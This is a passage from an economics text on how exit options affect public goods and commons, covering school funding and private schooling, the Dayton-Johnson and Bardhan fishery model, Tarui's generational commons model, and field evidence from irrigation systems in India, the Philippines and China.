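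Let *u* be the share of children in public school. With the parameters of the paper's numerical example, the tax rate that results is

0.22*u* / (1 + 0.22*u*).

The number 0.22 reflects how much parents care about having children and about educating them. If every child uses the public school, *u* is 1 and the tax rate is 18 per cent. If a fifth of the children leave, the rate falls to 15 per cent. Revenue drops by about 17 per cent, but the number of pupils drops by 20 per cent, so spending per remaining pupil rises by roughly 4 per cent.

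The school budget shrinks more slowly than enrolment because a tax rise hurts more when taxes are already high. When some pupils leave, a lower tax can maintain the old spending per child. Taxpayers mind a further rise less at that lower rate, so the parties offer slightly better schools. The tax in the three-family town would therefore settle between 6.67 and 10 per cent. In this model, greater inequality also helps a poor family of a given income, because more of the rich choose private schools and the public schools improve.

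The results are very different if only people above a certain income can vote. If all the voters use private schools, they vote for no public spending, and even the poorest families must pay for a private school or go without. If the same voters all use the public school, they vote for a good one and are content to stay. Neither situation changes easily, since no single rich family gains by switching to a bad school that its neighbours refuse to fund. In one of the paper's examples, where the poorest 20 per cent cannot vote, the same society can end up in any of three situations: every child in public school, about 30 per cent of children in public school with roughly half the spending per child, or no public schools.

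These multiple outcomes depend on parents committing to public or private school before the vote. If the government sets its total budget first and families choose schools afterwards, the alternative outcomes generally disappear. Where some families go private, public schools also get less per child than under the original timing, because the government knows that better schools would attract more pupils at taxpayers' expense. De la Croix and Doepke think parents often do commit first, particularly where going private also means moving to another neighbourhood.

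### What happens to public budgets

De la Croix and Doepke compared American states using data from around 2000. States with more private schooling spent slightly less on public education per resident, but the correlation (−0.10) was too weak to distinguish from zero. They spent clearly more per public-school pupil (a correlation of 0.52) and paid teachers higher salaries. The model predicts this pattern for a democracy. But these are simple correlations, and a rich state could easily have both expensive public schools and many private ones. Spending per pupil also doesn't measure the lost complaints that worried Hirschman.

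De la Croix and Doepke then compared public education spending in 158 countries between 1970 and 2002. Countries with the most political rights spent an average of 4.96 per cent of national income on it, against 4.07 per cent in the least free. Spending varied much more among the least free countries, as one would expect if rule by the rich can lead to either good public schools or almost none. They acknowledge that other explanations could fit this pattern.

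Two California votes give more direct evidence on the coalition of rich and poor. In 2000, school districts needed two thirds of the local vote to borrow money for schools. Proposition 26 would have lowered this threshold to half, and it failed with 48.7 per cent of the vote. Eight months later, Proposition 39, which set the threshold at 55 per cent, passed with 53.3 per cent. Brunner and Ross (2009) compared the two results district by district in *Is the Median Voter Decisive?*.

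If richer people always want more school spending, the deciding voter has the median income under the 50 per cent rule and an income at the 45th percentile under the 55 per cent rule. The wider the gap between those two incomes in a district, the more the choice of rule should affect later budgets, and the more support for the two propositions should differ. Brunner and Ross found this relationship, but the gap between the 35th and 40th percentiles predicted the votes better, which suggests that the deciding voter is poorer than the median.

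That fits Epple and Romano's coalition, but private schools can explain little of it. Only about 3 per cent of all households had children in a private school, and fewer than 2 per cent were high-income households that did. Older people without school-age children are a much larger group with little direct use for the schools. Where more voters were past the usual age for having children and had none at school, the deciding voter appeared to have a lower income.

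People may also vote for a service they have left. Buckley, Cuff and colleagues (2015) tested this with a laboratory experiment in *Support for public provision of a private good with top-up and opt-out*. Groups of five people with unequal incomes played for real money. Each player proposed a tax, and the middle proposal took effect. The tax went into a common fund that paid a return to everyone who used it. Players could then invest privately instead, but they still paid the tax and gave up their share of the fund.

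If everyone had followed their own financial interest, the tax would have been 26.5 per cent. The median-income player would have gone no higher, because at a higher rate the richest player would have come back and taken a share of the fund. The actual average was 54.6 per cent, about the same as when nobody could leave. The highest-income players supported the common fund well beyond their own financial interest, and the median-income players also proposed about twice the predicted rate.

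The result is encouraging, but the experiment may exaggerate people's generosity. Every player had each of the five incomes in turn, so rich players knew what it was like to be poor or soon would, unlike most wealthy parents. The instructions also described investment funds instead of schools, which kept any feelings about public education from affecting the players' choices.

Overall, the evidence gives little support to the fear that private schooling leaves public schools underfunded in democracies. The danger seems more serious where people who have left the public system also control its budget.

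### Making it cheaper to leave or better to stay

A voucher returns some of the tax money to families who go private. Suppose the richest family in the town still uses the public school, where three children share a budget of 20, or 6.67 each, and the town offers a voucher worth 4. If the family takes it and leaves, 16 remains for the other two children, who get 8 each. If the family had already left, the other two were getting 10 each, and the voucher reduces this to 8. A voucher smaller than spending per pupil helps the remaining children when it leads families to leave who would otherwise have stayed, but hurts them when it pays families who would have left anyway.

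Epple and Romano (2012) calculated which effect would be stronger in a vote. With incomes as unequal as in the United States as a whole, their model produced no voucher. With the narrower range of incomes in Douglas County, Colorado, it produced a voucher, a lower tax and higher spending per public-school pupil. The county's school board had recently approved a voucher worth about 55 per cent of public spending per pupil.

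Starting in 2007, New York City took the opposite approach and gave more money to public schools that a new formula showed to be underfunded. About half of the city's public schools gained an average of $450 per pupil, and the others kept what they had. Dinerstein and Smith (2015) studied what happened to nearby private schools in *Quantifying the Supply Response of Private Schools to Public Policies*, a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) conference paper.

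For each extra $1,000 per pupil, a public elementary or middle school gained 36 pupils compared with schools that got no increase. A small private school nearby became 4.8 percentage points more likely to close within six years, up from a usual rate of 16 per cent. Neighbourhoods where public schools gained money might have been declining anyway, so Dinerstein and Smith also looked at schools where the formula called for cuts. The city did not make these cuts because it had promised that no school would lose money. Dinerstein and Smith found no link between the cuts the formula called for and private school closures.

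Some children returned to public school because their private school closed, even though their parents had been happy to keep paying fees. In the published version, Dinerstein and Smith (2021) estimate that a fifth of the reform's effect on enrolment came from private schools closing or never opening. A private school is also a shared resource, and it needs enough families to cover its costs. The 2015 paper estimated that a typical Catholic school at risk of closing needed about 21 pupils in each elementary grade to stay open. If some families leave because the improved public school is good enough for them, the remaining families may lose their private school.

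These returns to public schools can reduce the redistribution that Besley and Coate described. According to the 2015 estimates, pupils moving from private to public schools raised the cost of the reform by 23 per cent. Their families added little tax revenue because they were already paying the tax.

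## Commons models from 1996: when the rich leave and when the poor do

Exit is more dangerous for a natural resource than for a public school, because people can use up the resource before they leave. A fisher who doesn't expect to be there next season has little reason to spare any fish this season, and can take most of them before going. In the canal example, only the large farmer had a reason to leave, since a well cost the same whatever the size of the farm. With other exit options, the poor leave first.

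In their fishery paper *Inequality and Conservation on the Local Commons* (1996), Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan worked out when the rich leave a commons and when the poor do. The *Economic Journal* published the final version in 2002. The two economists, who later wrote *Unequal Irrigators*, wanted to test Olson's idea that inequality helps a group because a member with a large stake will look after the shared good alone.

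### Two fishers and two seasons

In the model, two fishers share a stock of fish, *F*. Each fisher *i* has wealth *e*<sub>i</sub>, which stands for boats, gear and labour and is measured in the fish they can catch in a season. The fishers' combined wealth is *E*. Fishing doesn't use up wealth, so each fisher can use all of it in both seasons. If they try to catch more fish than there are, they divide the stock in proportion to the capacity each has sent out.

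Fish that remain after the first season multiply by a growth factor, *G*, before the second. If *F* is 100 and *G* is 3, fishers who catch nothing in the first season have 300 fish to catch in the second.

The second season is the last, so neither fisher holds back in it. Fisher *i* gets a share *e*<sub>i</sub>/*E* of the remaining stock, or (*e*<sub>i</sub>/*E*)*GF* if both have waited. Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan assume that *E* ≥ *GF*, so the two fishers together have enough boats to catch even the fully grown stock. Without this assumption, a shortage of boats might protect the fish. In the example *E* is 300, exactly *GF*, so when both fishers wait, each one's catch equals his or her wealth.

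Suppose one fisher waits and the other considers catching one fish now. If left in the water, that fish would become *G* fish by next season, and the second fisher would catch a share *e*<sub>i</sub>/*E* of them. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if *G* × *e*<sub>i</sub>/*E* is at least 1, or *e*<sub>i</sub> ≥ *E*/*G*. In the example the threshold is 100. A fisher below it would get back less than one fish for each fish left, because most of the growth would go to the other fisher.

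The table shows what happens as wealth becomes more unequal, choosing the outcome with the most conservation wherever more than one is possible.

| Wealth of the two fishers | Caught in the first season | Total catch over both seasons |
|---|---|---|
| 150 and 150 | 0 | 300 |
| 190 and 110 | 0 | 300 |
| 210 and 90 | 100 | 100 |
| 240 and 60 | 60 | 180 |
| 270 and 30 | 30 | 240 |
| 300 and 0 | 0 | 300 |

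When the split is 210 and 90, the poorer fisher is below the threshold. If the richer fisher waits, the poorer one can catch 90 now and 9 next season, which is more than the 90 she would get by waiting too. He can see that she would leave only 10 fish to grow, so he also fishes at once. They empty the fishing ground, and he gets 70 and she gets 30. Both would have caught more if they had both waited.

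When his capacity is 240 and hers is 60, she still fishes early but can catch only 60 fish. The other 40 grow to 120, and his share of those is 96. Fishing at once would have brought him only 80, so he conserves even though she doesn't. From this point on, more inequality means more conservation, because the fisher who won't wait has fewer boats. The relationship between inequality and conservation is therefore U-shaped. The larger fisher acts like Olson's large member only once the other fisher is too small to do much damage.

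Even two equal fishers may fail to conserve. If each expects the other to fish right away, both do, and they get 50 each instead of 150. Below, a fisher who "waits" is one who would wait if the other did.

### Adding a way out

Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan then let each fisher leave after the first season and earn ψ(*e*<sub>i</sub>) somewhere else. This is the fisher's exit option, and it may depend on wealth, since someone who leaves can take boats or money along. A fisher who is about to leave has no reason to spare any fish, and so catches as many as possible in the first season. That amount is min(*e*<sub>i</sub>, *F*), the smaller of the fisher's own capacity and the whole stock. The fisher waits if

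(*e*<sub>i</sub>/*E*)*GF* ≥ min(*e*<sub>i</sub>, *F*) + ψ(*e*<sub>i</sub>).

The left side is the catch from waiting until the second season. The right side is what the fisher gets by fishing at full capacity now and then leaving. This is a participation condition, except that the alternative to staying also includes whatever the fisher can catch before leaving.

One possible exit option is worth 3√*e* to someone with wealth *e*. This function is concave, so each extra unit of wealth adds less value than the one before. Another possible option is convex and worth max(0, 3(*e* − 150)), which is nothing for wealth up to 150 and 3 for each unit above that.

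If both fishers have a wealth of 150, each gets 150 by waiting. Fishing at once and leaving would bring 136.7 with the concave option and 100 with the convex one, so both wait in either case. The next table shows the same total wealth split into 190 and 110.

| Exit option | Fisher | Both wait | This fisher takes the fish and leaves while the other waits | Neither waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concave, 3√*e* | Poorer (110) | 110 | 131.5 | 68.1 |
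| Concave, 3√*e* | Richer (190) | 190 | 141.4 | 104.7 |
| Convex, max(0, 3(*e* − 150)) | Poorer (110) | 110 | 100 | 36.7 |
| Convex, max(0, 3(*e* − 150)) | Richer (190) | 190 | 220 | 183.3 |

With the concave option, the poorer fisher wants to leave, because leaving yields 131.5 and staying yields 110, while the richer one would rather stay. With the convex option, the richer fisher wants to leave instead, because leaving yields 220 and staying yields 190.

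Each fisher leaves if the exit option is worth more than the gain from waiting. Either could catch all 100 fish at once, so waiting gains the richer fisher 90 and the poorer one only 10. The concave option is worth 41.4 to the richer fisher and 31.5 to the poorer one. Leaving is worth a little less to the poorer fisher, but the fishery is worth far less to her, so she leaves. The convex option is worth 120 to the richer fisher and nothing to the poorer one, so the richer one leaves. Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan conclude that wealth matters only in relation to the exit option, so wealth alone doesn't predict who will leave.

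The last column shows the outcome of each case. If one fisher is going to empty the fishing ground, the other gains nothing by waiting and fishes at once too. They divide the 100 fish, and then each takes whatever the exit option offers. With the concave option, both lose heavily compared with waiting. With the convex option, the richer fisher loses little by helping to empty the ground, ending up with 183.3 instead of 190, while the poorer one loses two thirds of her income.

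A departure does much less harm when the person leaving can't take much. Suppose the split is 270 and 30, and the poorer fisher can get a job in town worth 25. She catches her 30 fish and leaves. The remaining 70 grow to 210, and the richer fisher catches them all. Without the job, she would still have fished early, but she would have stayed and taken another 21 fish in the second season, so her exit option makes him better off.

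### Why some exit options favour the rich

The simplest exit option is a job that pays everyone the same. If a factory offers each fisher 30, a fisher needs wealth of at least 130 to prefer waiting, so if one has 190 and the other 110, the poorer one leaves. If the factory pays 60, the threshold rises to 160. Two fishers with 300 between them can't both reach it, and with equal shares of 150, both leave. Full conservation is then possible only if one fisher owns everything. Equality helps only if an equal share is large enough to make staying worthwhile.

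Case studies often report that the large users leave, and Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan offer two explanations. One is that poor people can't borrow. A savings bond pays the same interest rate on any amount, so for people with savings, the value of the exit option may rise in a straight line with wealth. But many ways of earning a living elsewhere require a large sum at the start, such as the price of a bigger boat. A fisher who has half the price and can't borrow the rest gets nothing from the opportunity. Once wealth passes the amount needed, the value of the exit option rises steeply, which makes it convex. Similarly, in the canal example, only a large farm gains enough from a private well to cover the cost.

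With a convex exit option, a fisher can be too poor or too rich to conserve. In the example, a fisher waits only if their wealth is between 100 and 175. Below 100, the fisher earns more by staying and overfishing than by waiting, and above 175, they earn more by taking the fish and leaving. Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan prove that if exit options are convex and some division of wealth between two active fishers leads both to wait, an equal division does too.

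The other explanation is that rich and poor may have different equipment. An ocean-going trawler can move to another fishing ground, but a small wooden boat might sink on the way. If only the richer fisher has an exit option, the poorer one waits if she has at least 100, as in the original game. When he has 190 and she has 110, she waits, and so does he unless his trawler could earn more than 90 elsewhere.

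If instead only the poorer fisher has an exit option, and it is worth 3√*e*, she leaves and conservation fails at the same split of wealth. Whether conservation succeeds therefore depends on who has the exit options, as well as on how good they are and how unequal the group is. Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan regard the shape of real exit options as an empirical question, and their model cannot settle it.

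### Who should be able to punish early fishing

The two fishers can nearly always protect the fish if they can confiscate everything either of them catches in the first season, or if they can limit the number of boats that season. But in many villages only some people can enforce a rule. Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan therefore consider a case in which only one fisher can take the other's early catch, which they treat as a tax of 100 per cent.

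With the split of 190 and 110 and the concave option, the poorer fisher wants to take the fish and leave. If the richer one can confiscate her early catch, leaving brings her only the exit option of 31.5, so she waits and gets 110. He waits without being forced to, because 190 is more than 141.4. Giving her the power to confiscate instead would achieve nothing, because he would wait anyway and nobody could stop her from fishing early.

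With the convex option, the richer fisher needs restraining. He stays if the poorer fisher can confiscate his early catch, because leaving would bring him 120 and waiting 190. She also waits, because she gets 110 that way and could catch only 100 at once. If he held the power to confiscate instead, he would still take the fish and leave.

Both cases follow the same rule: the power should go to the fisher who would wait anyway. Two conditions must hold for this to work. The fisher with the power must prefer waiting even when nobody can punish early fishing, so in the convex case the poorer fisher needs wealth of at least 100. The other must prefer waiting to leaving with nothing, or

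(*e*<sub>i</sub>/*E*)*GF* ≥ ψ(*e*<sub>i</sub>).

If the richer fisher could earn more than 190 elsewhere, he would leave even if he had to hand over every fish he had caught, because confiscation would not reduce his earnings elsewhere.

Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan connect this to democracy, which can give the poor the power to tax the rich. Where local landlords or chiefs used to enforce the rules, a shift of power to the poor may weaken conservation if exit options are concave. If they are convex, the shift may do no harm and could even help.

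The fishers might also try paying the one who wants to leave. Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan consider agreements to divide the second-season catch of 300 differently. In the concave case, the poorer fisher needs at least 131.5 to stay and the richer one at least 141.4. The total is about 273, so there is enough for both. In the convex case, he needs 220 and she needs 100, and the total of 320 is more than the fishery can produce.

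He should still be willing to let her police him. If nobody can stop him, she expects him to empty the fishing ground, so she also fishes at once and he gets 183.3. If she can confiscate his early catch, he gets 190. He gains because giving up the ability to cheat lets her trust him, but the gain is small, and a slightly better exit option would eliminate it.

Villages often can't tailor payments to each person's situation. Baland and Platteau (2001), in *Economics of Common Property Management Regimes*, report that villages tend to give everyone the same quota, partly because users have an incentive to lie about their resources. Access to the commons also marks a person as a full member of the community, so unequal treatment would suggest unequal status. Equal quotas of 150 would keep both fishers in the concave example but lose the richer one in the convex example. In an earlier article,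 *The Ambiguous Impact of Inequality on Local Resource Management*, they concluded that inequality can either help or hurt when people conserve voluntarily, but that it tends to make people less willing to accept the rules they are offered.

### More users, shared work and later punishment

The model has only two fishers and two seasons, which is enough to show why the shape of the exit option matters but makes it a poor guide to how often conservation will succeed. With more users, the threshold is still *E*/*G*, but everyone can reach it only if *G* is at least as large as the number of users. The stock must therefore at least double between seasons for two fishers, which Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan admit may look worryingly high, and grow at least tenfold for ten. A large group without rules can still conserve in part if the users below the threshold have too few boats to empty the fishing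 ground.

The model also covers only restraint, whereas a canal or a fence needs labor to maintain. When a fisher leaves, the others have fewer rivals for the remaining fish, but when a farmer stops using a canal, the others have to do that farmer's share of the digging. Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson warn that the canal may decay if the community can't afford to hire workers. They add that if the people who leave are the most impatient, the rest may find it easier to keep to the rules.

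The model does not include impatience. A fisher who needs food now may not be able to wait for a larger catch, however large. Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan note that if poorer people discount the future more heavily, the effect is the same as if their fish grew more slowly, so inequality would make conservation harder even without an exit option.

Perhaps the most important omission is punishment after the last season. In Japan between 1600 and 1867, villages could gradually cut off contact with people who broke the rules of the commons. Baland and Platteau recount from earlier research that neighbours would eventually help an offender only with funerals and fires. Such penalties can deter cheating even if they come after the cheat has eaten the fish, but only among people who expect to stay in the village.

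### Generations that depend on one another

Nori Tarui's model has no final season and centres on later punishment. The fullest account is Tarui (2004), *Common-Property Resource Use and Outside Options*, a conference paper that became *Inequality and outside options in common-property resource use* (2007). Each person lives for two periods and works when young. Nobody can save or store fish, so old people eat only what the next generation gives them.

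The young agree to limit their catch and feed the old. If one of them breaks the agreement, every later generation fishes as hard as it can and gives the old nothing, so the cheat gets one large catch but goes hungry in old age.

Suppose the fishing ground can replace 100 fish in each period and has ten young fishers. Each is allowed 10 fish, eats 5 and gives 5 to an old person, and later receives 5 from the next generation. Tarui measures the benefit of eating *c* fish in one period by √*c*, so each additional fish adds less benefit than the one before. If people value both periods of their lives equally, someone who keeps the agreement gets √5 + √5, or about 4.47. Someone who breaks it by catching *a* fish and keeping them all gets √*a*. The agreement therefore holds as long as nobody can catch more than 20 fish, twice the permitted amount.

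For the general case, let β be the weight people give to their old age, from just above 0 to 1. The largest catch the stock can replace is *rK*/4, where *r* is its growth rate and *K* is the largest stock the waters can hold. Starting from a healthy stock, and if each fisher's share of the catch is proportional to effort, the agreement survives as long as

total fishing capacity of the young ≤ (1 + β²) × *rK*/4.

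A commons is more likely to survive where people are patient, the users are few and their equipment is simple. This fits the histories of many old village commons.

Inequality in skill makes no difference under this sharing rule, because a better fisher gains more from cheating but also gets more from the agreement. The result changes if everyone receives an equal share. Suppose nine of the fishers can catch 17 and the tenth can catch 25. The most skilled fisher gets √25 = 5 by cheating and only 4.47 by cooperating, so the agreement fails. It would have survived with proportional shares, because the ten can catch 178 in total and the limit is 200. Extreme inequality solves the problem in the two-season fishery but not in Tarui's model. Even if one person in each generation owned all the boats, that person could still leave too little for the next generation.

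### Jobs, roads and loans

Tarui then opens the village to three outside markets, which turn out to have different effects.

A job market does not harm the fishing agreement. If a fisher could catch 18 units by working full time and the agreement allows 10, catching the allowed amount takes just over half the available time, leaving the rest for paid work. A cheat who fishes full time has no time left to earn wages. High enough wages can even sustain an agreement that would otherwise fail, by drawing people out of fishing.

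This looks like the opposite of the two-season fishery, where a factory job could lead to the sea being fished out. The difference is that a job in Tarui's model doesn't really free workers from the village, because they can't save and still need its young people in old age. If wages could buy a pension, the village would presumably lose some of its hold over them, although Tarui doesn't model this.

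Access to a market for goods can break the agreement. Suppose each of the ten fishers can catch 18 fish, and villagers can swap fish one for one for manufactured goods after paying a fixed cost, such as transport. By Tarui's formulas, the agreement fails if the fixed cost is between 2 and 8 fish. It survives if the cost is 2 or less, and also if it is at least 8, because trade is then too expensive to tempt anyone into cheating.

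This is because the cost is the same for everyone. A cost of 5 takes half of an honest fisher's 10 fish, but less than a third of a cheat's 18. A new road that cuts the cost of reaching the market from 10 to 5 could therefore destroy an agreement that would survive a cut to 1. Tarui concludes that governments connecting remote villages to markets can reduce overuse by making access as cheap as possible.

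Small loans can encourage either cooperation or cheating. Villagers who keep to the agreement can already catch more than it allows, so they have no use for a loan to buy better nets, but cheats do. Loans for nets make cheating more attractive, while loans for making other goods raise the incomes of cooperators as well as cheats, in youth and in old age. Whether credit helps depends on which kind of investment brings the higher return. Tarui suggests that lenders may need to rule out loans for fishing gear where there is no outside work. Where wages are good, such loans could be useful because better gear lets people catch their permitted amount in less time and spend the rest earning wages.

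### When outside income pays for restraint

Baland and Platteau also argue that outside income can help or harm a shared resource. People who can earn well elsewhere have less interest in the commons and lose more wages for each hour they spend looking after it. Such people may be rich or poor. At a Ugandan forest project that Baland and Platteau visited, villagers had to deal with both poor charcoal-makers who moved from place to place and rich businessmen from the capital who owned trucks and hired workers to cut timber at night.

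Baland and Platteau expect that, if credit markets worked perfectly, good outside opportunities would harm the commons whenever they made people less interested in the resource or made their time more valuable. But poor villagers usually can't borrow. Restoring an overused forest or fishing ground may mean taking much less from it for several years, which a family with no other income can't afford, even if it would be better off in the end. Wages from elsewhere can feed the family in the meantime. In the two-season fishery, such wages would help a fisher wait if she could earn them in the first season whether or not she stayed, but an exit option pays her only if she leaves.

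The same distinction affects the cost of paying people to conserve. *The problem of economic incentives*, a chapter published by the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, suggests that poor users need help only until the resource has recovered. They then have good reason to look after it, because they have little else to live on. Users with good alternatives may need a permanent subsidy, equal to the difference between what they could earn elsewhere and what the conserved resource brings them. The chapter adds that it may be cheaper for the state to buy the resource.

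A forestry scheme in West Bengal fits this reasoning. It gave landless families ownership rights over poor land and asked them to plant trees on it. Free seedlings, some fertiliser and small payments for surviving trees were enough, because the land had no other use and the digging was done in months when farm work was scarce. Similar schemes made less progress in the state's more fertile districts, where both the land and the labour could earn more in other ways.

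It isn't always worth paying people to stay. According to the FAO chapter, there is no cause for concern when users run down a resource because they have something better to do, provided that nobody else suffers. However, somebody usually does when only the rich have something better to do. In the chapter's example, wealthy villagers in the dry parts of India replaced thorn fences with stone and wooden cart tyres with rubber. This left more of the common vegetation for the poor, but the wealthy villagers stopped caring about the commons and no longer used their authority to organise its repair.

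## Field evidence since the 1980s: canals, pastures and fisheries

The wealthy villagers who stopped needing thorn fences are one of many examples of well-off users losing interest in a commons. Field researchers have collected such cases since the 1980s, mostly in studies of a single village, forest or fishing ground that describe how people leave. Later surveys compared dozens of canals at once, which lets researchers check whether upkeep suffers where leaving is easy, but these surveys provide much weaker evidence about who leaves.

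### Fleets, herds and groundnut farms

In many parts of the world, fishers whose small boats tie them to one fishing ground have come into conflict with industrial fleets that can move to others. Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson review this and several similar cases and take them as evidence that exit options make cooperation harder.

In Mali and Mauritania, the owners of large herds usually lived elsewhere and took much less interest than small herders in local arrangements to prevent overgrazing. In Senegal, peasants and herders had used a forest lightly until a local branch of the Mourides, a Muslim brotherhood that grows groundnuts across the country, converted it to groundnut fields. The crop soon exhausted the soil. The brotherhood's national leadership could open up new land elsewhere, but the peasants and herders still needed the forest.

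In western Rajasthan, a dry part of India, large landowners could stop relying on shared grazing land without moving away. After some villages' grazing land became private, these landowners could grow much of their fodder on their own land and buy the rest. They tended to lose interest in looking after the grazing land that remained in common.

The fleets and the Mourides behaved like the departing fisher in the two-season model, using up the resource and moving on. The landowners in Rajasthan had a private substitute, so the harm they did was probably closer to that of the well owners at Kalladai. The Mourides in Senegal could move on because their brotherhood had other land to farm, whether or not its individual members were rich.

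Poor people did the damage in other cases. Fulani refugees from Guinea, who were more likely than other peasants to be landless, cut trees in the Senegalese Sahel to make charcoal for the growing cities. In southern Burkina Faso, immigrants were more likely than others to use destructive gathering methods in communal forests. Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson point out that these people had already left one place and had few ties to the new one.

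The participation condition can fail because a party has something better to go to or because staying offers so little. The second reason may apply to the refugees, who probably didn't have good exit options. A refugee with no land and no secure right to the forest may gain almost nothing from sparing a tree, even with nowhere better to go. In theory, either the rich or the poor may leave first, depending on whether exit options are convex or concave, but these cases don't include the earnings figures needed to tell which applied.

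Case studies are also prone to selection bias. A researcher who goes to a ruined forest will find someone who ruined it, and may never visit the forests that mobile users left in good condition. Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson therefore give more weight to surveys that cover many places.

### Buses, telephones and jobs off the farm

Bardhan (2000), in *Irrigation and Cooperation*, studied 48 irrigation units in Tamil Nadu, each in a different village. Half drew water from larger canal systems and half from tanks. The average unit had 53 households, with a little over a third of a hectare each. The survey recorded the condition of the channels, whether any group often broke the water-sharing rules, and whether the village had conflicts over water.

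It also recorded how well each village was connected to a town, for example by bus or telephone. Better-connected villages had worse-maintained channels, more rule-breaking and more conflicts, after allowing for other differences between the villages. It also found weaker evidence that farmers with another source of irrigation broke the water rules more often.

A survey in the Philippines measured outside opportunities differently. In 1998, Fujita, Hayami and Kikuchi compared 46 irrigators' associations in 25 state-built systems (*The Conditions of Collective Action for Local Commons Management*). They asked whether each association's members cleaned the canals together, coordinated planting dates, took turns with the water, and checked that farmers kept to the agreed schedules. Thirteen associations did all four and nine did none.

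Fujita and colleagues combined the four answers into a score and called an association active if its score was above average. In the areas of the 28 active associations, 16 per cent of households did not farm, compared with 34 per cent in the areas of the inactive ones. The relationship held after they controlled for water supply, the size of the association, population density and whether farmers had run a small communal canal before the state built the large one. Fujiie, Hayami and Kikuchi (2005) report the same relationship in the published version.

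The Philippine survey also suggests that outside jobs do not explain every neglected canal. Four of the five associations with plenty of water along the whole canal were inactive, as their farmers had little reason to organise.

### Whose way out?

Both surveys suggest that shared upkeep is harder where people have other opportunities. But neither shows that the opportunities belong to the rich.

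Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson acknowledge that Bardhan's measure of exit options doesn't show how unequally those options are distributed. Suppose two villages have the same bus service and equally silted canals. In one, the largest landowner runs a shop in town and no longer comes to organise the cleaning. In the other, the landowner comes, but the poorest farmers are away earning wages on building sites. Bardhan's measure would give both villages the same score.

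Besides carrying people to jobs, a bus may also bring in traders and raise local wages, so that everyone gives up more income for an hour of digging, including people who have no intention of leaving. The share of non-farming households is similarly ambiguous. It may be high because farmers themselves could easily find other work, which is how Fujita and colleagues interpret it, citing Hirschman. Or the other households may weaken the gossip and disapproval that farmers use against neighbours who don't help, since a shopkeeper who never needed the canal has no reason to shun a farmer who won't clean it.

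Fujita and colleagues left four associations, all inactive, out of their regression because the towns there were growing too quickly for reliable household counts. If outside jobs had also grown fastest in those places, the survey understates how closely outside jobs and failed cooperation are linked. Any survey of farmer-run canals has a similar problem, because it cannot include groups that have completely collapsed.

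Other surveys measure inequality but not exit. Tang, whose work Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson summarise, found 27 published case studies of irrigation that described how much family incomes varied. Where incomes were similar, 89 per cent of the systems had both good maintenance and farmers who followed the rules. The figure was 75 per cent where incomes varied moderately and 17 per cent where they varied widely. Tang warned against reading too much into this because many other case studies gave no information about incomes.

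Khwaja studied 123 roads, canals and other projects in the mountains of northern Pakistan and found that maintenance was worst in communities with middling inequality and better in very equal and very unequal ones. This resembles the U-shape in the two-season fishery. In the Tamil Nadu villages Bardhan studied, channels were worse maintained where landholdings were more unequal, with no improvement at high inequality.

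Baker studied 39 kuhls, the traditional canals of Himachal Pradesh in northern India, and argued that new jobs outside farming could put intolerable strain on a kuhl if its users came from several villages and castes and owned very different amounts of land. He argued that kuhls could withstand the same jobs if their users were more alike and depended heavily on the water. This suggests that exit threatens a canal more when its users are unequal, but Baker's measure of difference combines land with caste and village, so it can't isolate the effect of wealth.

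To settle the matter, a survey would need to follow the same households over several years and record their wealth, what they could earn elsewhere, and whether they still helped maintain the canal. It would also need a way to tell whether people left because their alternatives improved or because the canal got worse.

### Wells and failing tanks

Across Tamil Nadu, pumps and wells supplied 26 per cent of the irrigated area in 1960 and 54 per cent in 2005, according to IISD. As at Kalladai, it is hard to tell how much the wells ruined the tanks and how much failing tanks led farmers to dig wells.

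The example of the large farmer shows how easily the two can be confused. At first she stayed, because the canal left her with 50 a year and a well costing 120 would have left her with 30. Suppose the canal now fails one year in five. Its water is then worth an average of 120 a year to her instead of 150, so staying leaves her with 20 and she buys the well, even though wells have not become cheaper. She then stops cleaning the canal and it gets worse. A researcher will later find a new well beside a silted canal, as they would if cheap electricity had started the process.

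Kajisa, Palanisami and Sakurai (2007), in *Effects on poverty and equity of the decline in collective tank irrigation*, analysed 1999 village and household data from Tamil Nadu. They concluded that the spread of private wells was one major reason farmers stopped managing tanks together. *Institutional Landscapes in Common Pool Resource Management*, a study of tanks in South India, also found that an increase in private wells strongly reduced collective work, but it describes wells, migration and jobs outside farming as ways people coped with the tanks' decline. Wells could be both a cause of the decline and a response to it if each new well weakens the tank and each bad year for the tank leads to more wells.

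If this is right, repairing a tank may not be enough to bring the well owners back. Once a farmer has a well, only its running costs affect whether she keeps using it. In the example, if 70 of the 120 a year were repayments she owed whether or not she used the well, she would return to the canal only if it cost her less than 50. A subsidy that would have kept her from leaving may therefore be far too small to bring her back.

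The evidence on farmers without wells is clearer. Kajisa and colleagues predict that when collective management declines, farmers who rely only on the tank harvest less rice, while those with wells do not. The farmers without wells also lose income and consume less, because they can't make up the loss with farm wages or other work. The decline therefore increases poverty and inequality. In *The double tragedy of irrigation systems in Tamil Nadu, India*, Kajisa (2012) again found lower rice yields among farmers without wells once the tanks had deteriorated.

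Well owners may eventually run short of water too. *Are Wells a Potential Threat to Farmers' Wellbeing*, a working paper on Tamil Nadu, argues that access to groundwater undermined the upkeep of tanks and that farmers then overpumped the groundwater. With groundwater, it is also harder to see who is taking too much.

Some of the older evidence relied on asking people about the condition of their tank, which a farmer with a well may not know or care about. *Performance of community-based tank irrigation system and its determinants* instead used satellite images, combined with field surveys from two periods in 100 villages in Tamil Nadu. Tanks performed better where the community took part in managing them, so the loss of collective work seems to affect the tanks themselves as well as village customs.

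### When reservoir water became dearer

Evidence from Hubei, in central China, makes cause and effect easier to tell apart, because something other than the state of the canals changed farmers' reasons to leave. A 2002 tax reform separated the water charge from the land tax. Some reservoirs in the Zhanghe Irrigation System then charged by field area, and others by the volume of water, at up to 0.15 yuan per cubic metre. Local politics strongly influenced these prices. Groups facing high and low prices had been similar in size, land distribution and number of ponds, so comparing them comes fairly close to an experiment.

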